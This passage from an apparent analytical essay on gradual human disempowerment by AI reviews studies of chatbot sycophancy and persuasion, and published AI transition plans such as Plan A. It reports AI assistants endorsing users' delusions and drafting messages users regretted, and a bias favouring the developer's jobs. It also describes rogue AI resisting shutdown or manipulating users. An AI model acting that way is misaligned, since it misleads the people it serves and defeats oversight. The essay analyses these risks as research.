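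Users often asked for the responses they got. In some conversations, a user suspected that relatives or intelligence services were following them, the AI emphatically agreed, and the user elaborated further. In others, the AI wrote complete messages to users' partners or family members. Some users sent these messages and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Opus's ratings came within one level of a human rater's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because it counts a moderate rating as close enough to a severe one. Small errors also matter because severe cases are rare. If the system wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, mistakes would account for most of the severe cases of distorted belief. However, Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably too low, because many people who act on bad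 advice never go back to tell the chatbot.

The study also looked only at single conversations, all with one company's assistant, and didn't compare these users with people who had asked someone else. Friends and horoscopes also give bad relationship advice. The study therefore can't establish that people would have judged or acted better without AI.

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common over the period, rising sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs of actual harm rose in the summer and then fell.

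The rates also rose within risky subjects, so the increase was not just a result of more people discussing them. It roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 but built up over several months, so the new models probably can't explain all of it. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The sample could also have changed as the models improved. If fewer people complained about broken code, for example, personal conversations would make up a larger share of the feedback even if they hadn't become more common.

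Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They also did so when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but not when they showed signs of regretting an action or a value judgement. A company that trains its models to win approval might therefore encourage false beliefs without noticing.

Sharma and colleagues tested this risk with a preference model, which predicts which answers people would prefer and is used to train assistants. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, had Claude produce 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to select among them. Selecting more strongly for answers the model scored highly didn't change the rate of disempowering responses much, which suggests that ordinary training with this model would neither make the problem much worse nor correct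 it.

The connection with gradual disempowerment is more speculative. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they have to compete with AI systems working alone. For example, an analyst who lets an assistant make most of the judgements in her policy briefs might produce five in the time a colleague needs for one, so her employer would give her more of the work. If her briefs consistently express values she doesn't hold, important work could drift away from human values even though a person still signs it. The study didn't examine whether these teams win, whether their work is consistently skewed, or whether institutions change as a result.

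### Can AI change people's minds?

Sharma and colleagues usually couldn't tell how far a chatbot had changed someone's opinions, because they didn't know what the person had thought beforehand. Hackenburg and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute or Oxford University, measured this directly. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 text conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people.

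In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted with a human or an AI, without being told which, and rated the proposal again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group talked to ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics, so the researchers could subtract any change that would have happened anyway. Most groups of human persuaders had a strong incentive to do well because they could win prizes of up to £1,000.

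| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, in points | AI's additional shift |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader, depending on the persuader's group. Forty-three of the debaters tried again after eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They used more facts than before, but their results didn't improve by a statistically significant amount.

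The AI's advantage in persuasion seems to have come from the amount it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and started almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants were very bad at noticing when their partner's claims were false.

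In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

These effects mostly wore off. In September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of the participants for their opinions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. A single conversation therefore has little lasting influence, but people who talk to AI every day might be persuaded repeatedly, and nobody has tested what that does.

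The participants were also paid volunteers who gave a stranger 15 minutes of attention. A campaign would struggle to get that from most voters, and a friend might be far more persuasive than a stranger. Within these limits, the experiments are good evidence that a charity or political party could get better results by replacing some paid persuaders with AI. That makes replacement more attractive, but in the experiments a person always chose the cause.

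### From individuals to institutions

Even much stronger results of this kind would not show that people are losing influence over institutions. A voter in the invented country who wants housing on the disputed land may understand the situation perfectly, judge it by her own values and vote accordingly. She is fully empowered by Sharma and colleagues' definition, even though she can't change the decision. A man who believes a chatbot's claim that his neighbours are spies is badly disempowered by the same definition, but his employer and his government may need him as much as ever. Sharma and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without this personal disempowerment.

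Effects on individuals also don't simply add up. If AI systems persuade some voters to support higher taxes and others to oppose them, the election result may hardly change. But if one company's assistant argues for the same side with everyone, even small effects might matter in a close election. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the builders of persuasive AI could gain power by deciding which positions their models argue for, which would be a form of power concentration. They also suggest that cheap persuasion might help small charities and grassroots campaigners compete with richer rivals.

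Better evidence would come from comparing institutions before and after they automated, to see whether they became less responsive to the people they serve. A city that automated its planning department, for instance, might start to ignore objections that it used to act on. The argument also predicts that US workers should have lost political influence as labour's share of income fell, but it would be very difficult to identify the cause of any loss because trade unions, global trade and the media all changed during the same years.

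### Would the process continue?

A loss of influence today might also stop or reverse. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios are unlikely to happen as described because they treat society as almost passive. He focuses on Kulveit and colleagues and on Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harms, and argues that both describe feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down.

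He says that such scenarios assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while society is disrupted. His clearest example is a 2025 model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama, in which AI improves itself until it reaches a technological singularity, a point of runaway progress. They state that the model "operates under the assumption of no external disruptions" apart from limited resources. That assumption would be strange if millions of people were losing their jobs.

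The criticism fits *Gradual Disempowerment* less well. Kulveit and colleagues don't state this assumption, and their argument needs AI to become a competitive substitute for people eventually, but not on any particular schedule. A ten-year interruption would delay the process, and whether it did more would depend on how people used the time.

Jedlička's more serious objection concerns how people would react. He first argues that people will respond to what they expect AI to do to them, possibly well before it happens. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, for example, they withdraw their money and it does fail, whatever its finances were like before.

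People displaced by AI may also organise. English textile workers broke machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI and demanded rules to protect their work. Jedlička thinks the people AI displaces may be unusually good at organising, because many will be highly skilled professionals. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the industry, and movements of people it has harmed.

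Personal relationships with AI could increase either support for it or resistance to it. People who grow up with AI companions may defend them, while others may resist systems that seem to restrict their freedom, a reaction psychologists call reactance.

Political decisions can also set a technology on a course that is hard to change. Britain settled a dispute over the width of its railway tracks with an Act of Parliament in 1846, and early rules for AI could be similarly hard to undo. The European Union, China and the United States are already making different rules, so Jedlička doubts that one process would unfold everywhere. This is a problem for Kulveit and colleagues, who describe the eventual disempowerment as "global and permanent".

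He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden change in society that people bring about because they expect a technological singularity. It could redirect AI development or stop it, in which case the prediction of superhuman AI would have helped prevent superhuman AI.

Jedlička is right that *Gradual Disempowerment* covers pressures towards automation in much more depth than resistance to them. But more than a year before his paper, Kulveit and colleagues did ask whether people would notice the danger and coordinate to stop it, and they answered "not necessarily". Companies could spend some of their profits from AI on changing laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

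A successful protest might also move the problem elsewhere. If displaced workers won a generous public income, paid for by taxing AI companies, they would depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes. Similarly, if people asked the state to protect them from manipulative AI content, the state could gain more control over what they read.

Jedlička's own examples also show the limits of resistance. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a revolt interrupted them. He doesn't estimate how likely any of this is, or say when resistance would be strong enough to succeed. His argument gives good reason to doubt that the process would be smooth, but less reason to doubt that it would end in disempowerment.

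The screenwriters could pressure the studios because the studios still needed their scripts. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI would gradually take that leverage away, so resistance would have its best chance early, while employers still need workers and governments still need soldiers. Those may also be the years when resistance seems least urgent, particularly if wages rise for a while before they collapse.

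## What do published plans count as success?

If resistance has its best chance early, now is the time to make preserving people's influence part of transition plans. Kulveit and colleagues wrote that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Someone writing a transition plan could still count a slow loss of influence as failure without knowing how to prevent it, or mention it and deliberately set it aside. The lack of a solution therefore doesn't show that people who write these plans ignore the problem.

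The best plans for testing the stronger claim are those that extend to superintelligence and whose authors explain what outcome they want. AI developers' published safety frameworks are less useful because their purpose is much narrower. A company writes one to decide which dangerous capabilities it will test its models for and what precautions it will take if it finds them. If a framework doesn't mention wages or elections, that is little evidence of what the company thinks a good future would look like.

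Two works suit the test well because their authors discuss success in detail. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith opens his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* by defining what would count as solving it for superintelligent AI. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a story about the next 14 years in which the US government makes good choices and other countries behave as they plausibly would. Its writers are forecasters best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario that ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. They call the course of action in *AI 2040* Plan A because they recommend it, but they don't predict that it will happen.

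They also sketch some alternatives, which Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, explained in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in July 2026. Under Plan C, the United States races China to superintelligence but accepts safety rules that shorten its lead by a few months. Plan B adds efforts to hold back Chinese AI, possibly including sabotage. Under Plan S, governments stop the creation of new AI models, but people keep using the old ones. Plan D, for "do nothing", is the absence of a plan.

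| Plan | What must be avoided | End state | Slow loss of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's solution to alignment | AI systems that nobody intended to seek power ending up dominant | Some people can safely use superintelligence for its main benefits | Mentioned but set aside |
| Plan A | Loss of control, concentration of power, world war, the harm from mass job loss, misuse | Aligned superintelligence from 2040, with human governments still making policy | Named as a problem and partly addressed |
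| Plan S | The dangers of building more capable AI | People keep using existing models and nobody builds new ones | Slowed, but as a side effect |
| Plans B and C | China winning the race, and loss of control | The United States reaches superintelligence first, with some safeguards | Absent |

Kokotajlo rejects Plans B and C, so their supporters might describe the aims more generously than he does.

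Plan S may do more for people's influence than any of the other plans, because employers and governments would presumably still need people for whatever today's models couldn't do. Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI progress stopped today, the next 20 years would bring a change comparable to the arrival of the internet, because people have barely begun to find uses for existing models. Still, he sees it as a real advantage that Plan S would cause much less upheaval than continued progress. He prefers Plan A because he thinks an agreement to stop would eventually break down, perhaps when a new president took office, and leave everyone where they started.

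### Carlsmith's definition

Carlsmith says that someone has solved the alignment problem if four things are true:

- **Safety:** there has been no "loss of control" to AI.
- **Benefits:** people have access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI.
- **Creation:** somebody has built superintelligent AI agents, meaning systems that act on their own in pursuit of goals.
- **Elicitation:** people can safely get those agents to use their main beneficial abilities.

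He counts Safety and Benefits together as "victory", even if nobody builds superintelligent agents. People might get much the same benefits from other sources, such as narrower AI systems or enhanced human minds. He calls Safety without Benefits a "costly non-failure", which he would accept if he had to. He calls only a loss of control a failure.

A lot depends on what counts as a loss of control. Carlsmith says an AI system has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended. It might resist being shut down, ignore instructions, manipulate its users or help other systems do these things. In a loss of control, this happens on such a scale that rogue systems dominate the planet and people are sidelined or dead. That could happen even if many systems with different goals went rogue separately and kept fighting or trading with one another.

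Carlsmith considers a future in which people voluntarily hand over so much power that AI systems run civilisation or control most of its resources, though none of them ever goes rogue. He says this could be bad, but he doesn't count it as a loss of control. He thinks researchers have too often confused the problem of stopping AI systems from seeking power in unintended ways with the problem of making sure things go well when AI systems have power. His series is about the first problem.

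The invented country, whose AI systems are obedient, therefore passes on Safety. It probably also passes on Benefits, which only requires that some people could use superintelligence to do good things if they chose to. Carlsmith accepts that a totalitarian regime could meet this condition while using its AI mostly for bad ends. If the invented country's AI systems were superintelligent, its sympathetic minister could ask them to cure a disease, and the country would count as a victory by Carlsmith's definition.

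However, Carlsmith's definition would seem to exclude a world in which no human can direct AI towards anything useful, though it would allow one in which a handful of people can. If competition became so fierce that nobody, not even the owners of the AI firms, could spare any computing power for curing diseases, then no one would be in a position to use superintelligence for people's benefit, and Benefits would fail. Carlsmith doesn't discuss this case, but it seems to follow from his wording.

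He does see a connection between handing power to AI systems and an AI takeover. He imagines a range of catastrophes that differ in how much power the systems had before they went rogue. At one extreme, a system escapes from a high-security laboratory where nobody was using it. At the other, people have already put AI systems in charge of companies, governments, courts and armies, and nobody can stop the ones that go rogue. Someone who cared only about preventing a takeover would therefore still have a reason to slow gradual disempowerment, because each function that people hand over makes a later takeover easier.

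### When Carlsmith's solution is not enough

Carlsmith lists five stricter standards that his definition doesn't require.

| Standard | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Safety at all scales | People could safely go on to build the most powerful AI that is possible |
| Fully competitive safety | They could do this while keeping up with extremely careless rivals |
| Permanent safety | No loss of control would ever happen |
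| Near-term safety | No loss of control would happen for roughly the first few decades |
| Complete alignment | AI systems would fully share the values people would hold after ideal reflection |

He says that solving alignment in his sense isn't enough, especially if competition continues. One developer might have safe superintelligence while a more powerful and less cautious rival is about to lose control of its own AI, or a rogue system might already have escaped. The careful developer's methods might also work for today's systems but be too slow or expensive for the next ones.

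Carlsmith's worry about competition is that somebody else's AI will go rogue, which is a different danger from the one Kulveit and colleagues describe. The first four standards in the table are also only about loss of control, so a world could meet them all and still resemble the invented country. Complete alignment is about what AI systems value, and it is less clear whether people in a world that met this standard could lose their influence in the same way.

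Carlsmith comes closer to describing gradual disempowerment when he explains why he wants to solve alignment. He wants civilisation to follow a good course, and he expects human abilities to become radically uncompetitive along the way. People may soon find it hard to understand the choices AI systems make on their behalf. He writes that even without economic or military competition, people might be tempted to use their own judgement in less and less of life and defer to AI about the rest.

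He hopes instead that, at least for a while, people will still try to understand their situation and shape it themselves, with AI systems as honest and friendly assistants. He says people may eventually be right to hand everything over, but they don't yet know how to make that decision well. One reason a transfer of power to AI might be right, he thinks, is that AI systems might have interests that matter morally, in which case people could owe them some freedom or political participation.

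Carlsmith hopes people will keep their influence, but he doesn't include it in his success criterion. He expects what he calls "transition benefits" to fill the gap, meaning safe superintelligent help with the move to a world of advanced AI. People could ask for help making the next generation of AI safe, improving cooperation between governments or deciding what to do next. They could presumably also ask how to stop losing influence.

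That makes his narrow definition more reasonable than it first appears. He offers it as a milestone, and warns against trying to solve the whole future in advance. But before that milestone is reached, firms and governments could replace most of their workers with AI well short of superintelligence. The people who lost influence would then have little say over how anyone used the superintelligent help. The Benefits condition guarantees only that "some humans" have access to it, and those humans could ignore excellent advice on how to keep ordinary citizens influential.

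### How Plan A works

Kokotajlo names five main dangers of building superintelligence, from least to most worrying: misuse by criminals and small rogue states, job loss, a third world war, concentration of power, and loss of control. *Buying Into the Singularity*, a podcast that interviewed two of Plan A's other authors, lists three outcomes the plan is meant to avoid: loss of control, permanent concentration of power, and a world war.

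The shorter list leaves out jobs, the most relevant item on Kokotajlo's own list. He argues that people's political power comes officially from their votes but in practice also from their money, their freedom to move abroad, and what they contribute to the economy and the army. He says that if people become "just mouths to feed", governments will have much less incentive to care about them, and that something has to be done about this. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes the same argument at greater length. Plan A's authors did not overlook the problem, although Kokotajlo ranks it fourth out of five.

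The story begins with a world much like today's. Software engineers spend more of their time managing AI agents, AI companies grow richer, and AI becomes the main issue in the 2028 US presidential election. Left alone, the companies would reach superintelligence in 2030. The new president instead proposes a deal to China, based on four principles:

1. **Buy time.** Governments forbid an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that makes AI better and progress gets faster and faster. AI continues to improve, but at a pace closer to that of recent decades.
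2. **Make research transparent.** Companies publish what happens in the data centres where they train AI, including their methods. Data centres that serve customers stay private.
3. **Spread AI widely.** Several companies in several countries reach a similar level, so that none of them has a monopoly.
4. **Make progress reversible.** If the deal breaks down, the data centres built since it began get destroyed, and any new race starts from roughly where the old one stopped.

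The last principle has some odd consequences. The United States puts new data centres in Mongolia, and China puts some in Canada, so that each can carry out its threat to destroy the other's data centres without bombing the other's territory and starting a world war.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, adds in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two governments control the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones and move them to licensed data centres that each side can inspect. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. It gives the remaining 1.5% as one reason not to wait for ever, since a secret project might use hidden chips to build dangerous AI after a decade or more. Any plan that depends on holding back competition raises the question of whether such a deal would last that long.

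In the mid-2030s, the governments pause AI at about the level of the best human experts in nearly every profession. Researchers don't trust these systems at first, so AI models from rival companies monitor everything they do, and teams of people and AI systems keep trying to defeat the safeguards so others can strengthen them. Researchers then use the pause to redesign the models until they are honest and cooperative in ordinary conditions. Huge numbers of these models work on alignment, perhaps thinking a hundred times faster than people, until they find designs that people can trust with much greater power. The governments can continue the pause if this work fails.

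Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments follow Plan A. The authors' estimates of the chance that governments will do something like it range from 5% to 20%. They call Plan A the least bad plan they know.

### The pause does not stop the replacement of workers

In Plan A, the pause limits how capable AI systems are, but companies can still make many more of them. The human population grows by a few per cent a year at most, while the number of AI workers grows as fast as factories can produce chips and robots. Kokotajlo thinks this could mean doubling once or twice a year. AI workers have little effect on economic growth while they are a small part of the workforce, but once they outnumber people, the whole economy grows nearly as fast as they do.

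In the scenario, output is already growing by about 85% a year in 2032 and 2033. Governments worry about the upheaval and agree to limit growth to about one doubling a year. They use a cap-and-trade system that restricts total computing power and the number of robots, and makes companies pay for their share. Even so, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036 or 2037.

The "slowdown" therefore delays superintelligence by ten years but delays the replacement of workers by only a few years at most. More than nine in ten Americans are out of paid work three or four years before anyone builds superintelligence. By the time citizens decide whether to trust a superintelligence with more power, they will have lost most of the influence that came from their work.

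The fourth principle doesn't help much with this, because it makes only the building of data centres reversible. A government can destroy a data centre in an afternoon, but it can't restore the skills an accountant hasn't used for five years. By then, AI would also be doing much of the country's work, and destroying the data centres would stop that work.

Plan A may well be wrong about the speed. Economists who expect factories, laws and habits to slow the change would find yearly doubling hard to believe. If the same change took until 2060, people would have longer to adapt, but Plan A's criterion for success would be the same, because the plan accepts a country with almost no human workers, provided that other things go well.

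### How Plan A distributes income

Companies' payments for computing power and robots fund a citizens' dividend. Alexander puts it at $25,000 per person a year when it starts in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. *Buying Into the Singularity* discusses $1 million a year, rising to $10 million by 2040. These figures account for an extreme fall in the price of most goods, so they describe what the money would buy more than the number of dollars people would receive.

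Paying $1.6 million a year to each of the roughly 340 million people now in the United States would cost more than $500 trillion annually, well over ten times the size of today's US economy. People in the scenario live in new apartments built by robots, and Kokotajlo says their material needs are more than met. A reader's comment under the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes a footnote in which average real wealth rises about 200-fold during the 2030s. An average doesn't show how wealth is distributed, but paying everyone $1.6 million a year would end ordinary poverty.

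The dividend would protect people well against absolute disempowerment for as long as it lasts. People would share in the proceeds of AI growth, so they could bid against AI-run businesses for land and energy. The dividend is also tied to computing power, so it would rise automatically as companies build more data centres, without anyone having to win approval for an increase each year.

Kokotajlo argues that the dividend spreads power as well as money, because growth would otherwise enrich only a few companies. This argument has some merit, since the dividend could preserve people's influence as buyers after they lost their wages. Firms have to make what customers will pay for, and people with large incomes would be very good customers. They could also give money to campaigns, fund newspapers or hire lawyers.

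But the dividend would not make anyone need the people who receive it. If a fifth of the remaining American workers went on strike in 2037, fewer than 2% of the population would stop work, and the AI systems and robots would carry on. The government would resemble an oil state's, with revenue from permits for computing power instead of oil. A larger dividend would give people more to lose if the government threatened to cut it.

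Like Norway's oil money, the dividend might do little political harm in a country with strong courts and honest elections. But it would then depend on those institutions and couldn't easily replace them if they failed.

### Whether Plan A keeps citizens' influence

Several other measures in Plan A are meant to protect people's influence directly. Here Kokotajlo mainly worries that a few company bosses or politicians could secretly decide what AI systems value. He mentions an experiment in which Claude advised someone choosing between a job they were passionate about and one that paid more. Claude was more likely to recommend the better-paid job if it was at Anthropic, Claude's developer, than if it was at OpenAI. The difference wasn't huge, but a similar bias in millions of conversations about politics could influence an election without anyone noticing.

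Transparent research would let outsiders check whether a company had deliberately trained such a bias into its AI. Kokotajlo compares this to the list of ingredients on food, which doesn't guarantee a healthy diet but makes customers less dependent on the manufacturer's word. Having many similar AI products would also help, because people could switch to another. The authors prefer full publication to confidential inspection because inspectors might be corrupt, or might miss things that a rival company or an angry academic would find.

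They also hope for AI advisers that answer honestly and predict the effects of policies well. These would help voters resist propaganda, notice when they were losing power, and act to stop it. Governments could ban "superpersuasion", the use of AI to persuade people far more effectively than any human could, in response to results like those of Hackenburg and colleagues. Voters in the scenario also press politicians to answer questions under a reliable lie detector.

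Under another proposal, an AI auditor would search a person's private data to answer one permitted question, such as whether she is a terrorist, and then delete itself without revealing anything else. Kokotajlo thinks this would let governments collect less data. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, doubted that it would restrain a president who wanted to be a dictator. Kokotajlo replied that governments already collect a great deal of data, and that a limit on how they use it is better than none.

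Most of these measures would work best against people who are hiding something, and nobody in the invented country is. The voter who wants housing already knows why she can't have it. An honest AI adviser would confirm that the minister's forecasts are accurate, and the minister would pass a lie detector test if she said she sympathises with the voters.

The advisers could be more useful earlier, when most people still have jobs. Gradual disempowerment is hard to resist partly because each step looks sensible on its own. A trusted forecast of where the steps lead might persuade people to organise while they can still strike. But Kokotajlo's hope that people will notice their disempowerment "and then act to stop it" depends on people still having some way to act.

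Plan A's measures against monopoly can reduce power concentration while leaving the pressures behind gradual disempowerment in place. If several companies in several countries have equally good AI, no single boss can dictate terms to everyone else. But competition also prevents any one company from keeping human managers if the others won't. A monopolist would face less of this pressure, though monopoly has obvious dangers of its own.

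When asked whether public scrutiny would be enough to stop a president who wanted to become a dictator, Kokotajlo said it wouldn't. He claims that power would be less concentrated under Plan A than under the alternatives he considers, but he doesn't claim that it would be less concentrated than it is now. He asks others to propose a better plan.

### The handover in 2040

In the scenario, researchers are confident by about 2040 that their AI systems are fully aligned. Alexander, who stresses that the opinions in his post are his own, says governments then hand the "sovereignty layer" to these systems and keep the "policy layer". A president would still make everyday decisions, but if someone attempted a coup or tried to launch nuclear weapons for no reason, the AI systems that controlled those weapons would refuse. Superintelligence comes later and helps plan humanity's long-term future in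 consultation with human governments.

People choose this handoff, whereas in gradual disempowerment nobody decides at any point to hand over control. The authors attach a demanding condition to the handoff, and Kokotajlo emphasises that nobody has to go ahead if alignment is still unsolved.

A handover of this kind could even restore a protection people lost when AI replaced human soldiers, who could refuse orders. In Alexander's account, the automated army can also refuse orders, at least from someone staging a coup, and might do so more reliably than people would.

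The difficulty is who decides what the army will refuse to do. The AI systems would have whatever values people gave them during the 2030s. Alexander expects each country either to choose those values itself or to leave the choice to companies and individuals. An authoritarian government might choose systems that treat a peaceful uprising as a coup. A democracy might choose well, but its citizens would be making that choice soon after they had stopped being needed.

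Keeping humans in charge of the policy layer also doesn't guarantee that citizens are protected. Politicians in the invented country still control that layer, but the consequences of ignoring their AI systems' advice are too serious for them to do so. A coordinated pause might make those consequences less serious, since countries that have agreed to limit growth have less to fear from falling behind. Alexander's division of government into two layers settles who has formal authority, but it would protect citizens only if they could still influence the people who held that authority.

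### Permanent shares of the future

The scenario's trade-off between income and influence is clearest in its epilogue, which *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes and criticises. Everyone receives claims to resources in space and may sell them, and some people use wealth they had before superintelligence to buy up other people's galaxies. This creates a permanent underclass, though its members are rich by 2026 standards and have certain universal rights. According to the post, the epilogue presents this as a tolerable drawback of an otherwise wonderful outcome.

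The post argues that much more is at stake than how many mansions someone can own. In the very long run, energy and computing power could determine how long a person lives, so somebody with one galaxy might die about a thousand times sooner than somebody with a thousand. The post compares the design to the privatisation of Russian industry after the Soviet Union collapsed. Ordinary people received shares in state companies, most sold them cheaply, and within a decade control had passed to a few owners.

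As a remedy, the post suggests forbidding the sale of these claims, much as Americans can't sell their rights to Social Security. It also suggests leaving most of space unallocated so that later generations can decide. The epilogue itself includes a similar idea, which is to distribute 10% of the resources immediately, 10% after a century and 10% after a millennium.

They also consider how to protect ownership over such distances. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* quotes a passage from their supplement on space, in which every spacecraft sent to settle another star carries a superintelligent guard to stop the settlers from seizing what belongs to others. The guard would protect small owners from theft, but it would defend large owners just as reliably, which might make an unfair distribution almost impossible to correct.

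Inequality between people is closer to power concentration than to gradual disempowerment, and the galaxies are too remote for us to learn much from them about the 2030s. But the epilogue does suggest that Plan A treats a large and lasting difference in influence as acceptable, as long as everyone is rich and has basic rights. The critic disagrees but still ranks Plan A's future among the best 5% of realistic futures. Someone can reasonably hope for that future without defining success by it.

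### How far the claim holds

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* looks further ahead than Carlsmith or the AI Futures Project, and proposes ways to stop civilisation from committing itself to one course too early. They include preventing autocracy after AI matches human abilities, delaying decisions about space, making new global institutions explicitly temporary and slowing the intelligence explosion. These are ideas for further research, not a transition plan, and Forethought warns that some might conflict with reducing existential risk. Slowing the intelligence explosion might help against gradual disempowerment. The other three would help mainly if disempowerment depended on a particular ruler, decision or institution, which it may not.

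Two of the five plans in the table leave out the slow loss of influence altogether, but both appear only in a summary by someone who opposes them. Plan S would slow the loss as a side effect. Carlsmith discusses the problem but excludes it from his definition. Plan A treats it as a danger and proposes measures against it. None of the five clearly counts a peaceful and prosperous world as a failure if its people have lost their influence.

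Five plans from two sources are too few to show what most plans contain, but they are enough to refute the claim that everyone who writes such plans ignores gradual disempowerment. They do less to undermine Kulveit and colleagues' original statement that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. Plan A is concrete, but it explains how people would keep an income much more convincingly than how they would keep any power over those who pay it.

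## Why do plans leave slow loss of influence out?

Some authors say they set gradual disempowerment aside because they are working on a different problem, consider a takeover more urgent, expect safe superintelligence to help with whatever comes later, or know of no remedy. These reasons can be sincere and still be bad. Critics suspect other causes, such as a preference for dangers that companies can test for or an interest in selling AI that replaces workers, though such motives can exist without explaining much of the omission.

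### Working on one problem

Carlsmith wants to limit his series to the more technical side of alignment, and he leaves out even the question of how to stabilise the world once somebody has safe superintelligence. One reason is that some ways of stabilising it would require a lot of top-down control, which he finds scary in its own right. A plan that promised to keep people influential for ever might raise the same worry, since somebody would have to enforce it.

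*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar reason on behalf of AI developers. It describes how Google DeepMind hopes to prevent AI from severely harming humanity, and sorts the dangers into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, so nobody could prevent them just by changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment. Gradual disempowerment fits this description closely.

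Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their plan because they think ordinary precautions such as testing will make severe ones unlikely. They also leave out structural risks, without saying these are unlikely, because each may need its own approach and because the solution often lies in new norms or institutions, which an AI developer can't easily supply.

That is a sensible way for engineers to divide up the work, since people who are good at training models probably shouldn't design the tax system. Shah and colleagues also expect their research to help governments, for instance by making it possible to train models to follow rules that are hard to state precisely. But this division of work only justifies developers in leaving out new institutions. A plan for whole governments, like Plan A, can't treat building them as somebody else's job.

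Critics say developers write plans about what they control, and one developer's own researchers evidently agree. OpenAI's guidelines for its models have the same limit. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, "human agency" is one of five core values in the version of 29 October 2026, which also requires models to help users make their own decisions. A company can train its models to do this, but it doesn't control whether governments act on what those users decide.

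### Dangers that companies can test for

Tests for misuse are fairly easy to design. As Shah and colleagues describe the process, a company works out how someone could do severe harm with AI, chooses tasks that require the same abilities, and decides what score would be dangerous. If a model scores below that level, the company can argue that the model needs no special safeguards. If it scores higher, the company adds safeguards and asks testers to get around them.

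thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, complains that OpenAI's safety framework covers only specific dangers that somebody has named and can measure. OpenAI openly says that this is how it chooses. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria that a danger must meet before the company gives it the closest attention. Gradual disempowerment would probably meet only some of them.

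| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Does gradual disempowerment meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A path by which AI could cause severe harm | Probably |
| Measurable | Tests of a model's abilities that closely track the potential for harm | No |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Not while people stay well off |
| Net new | Nobody could have caused it with the tools available in 2021 | Probably |
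| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to repair it | Only if the loss is permanent |

Measurement is therefore only one obstacle. Even if researchers could measure influence perfectly, OpenAI's definition of severe harm would exclude the invented country, because nobody there has died and the economy is growing. The framework also lists persuasion neither among the dangers OpenAI tracks nor among those it is still researching, although Hackenburg and colleagues have shown that persuasion can be measured quite precisely.

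OpenAI accepts rough measures for some other dangers. A model reaches the "High" level for AI self-improvement if it helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer working as their assistant would. The company could presumably set a similar level for how much of an accountant's job a model can do. But that wouldn't show how much influence people had lost, which depends on what employers and governments do with the model. The model would get the same score whether a ministry used it to draft letters or to decide who receives benefits.

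That justifies leaving slow loss of influence out of a framework for testing models, but a transition plan can also cover what institutions do. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision. They admit that influence is hard to measure because there is often nothing outside these systems to compare them with. But Carlsmith doesn't set a measurable threshold for loss of control either, so a need for measurement can't explain why he leaves out slow loss of influence.

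In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed some of the framework's thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The criteria may therefore change.

### The case for waiting

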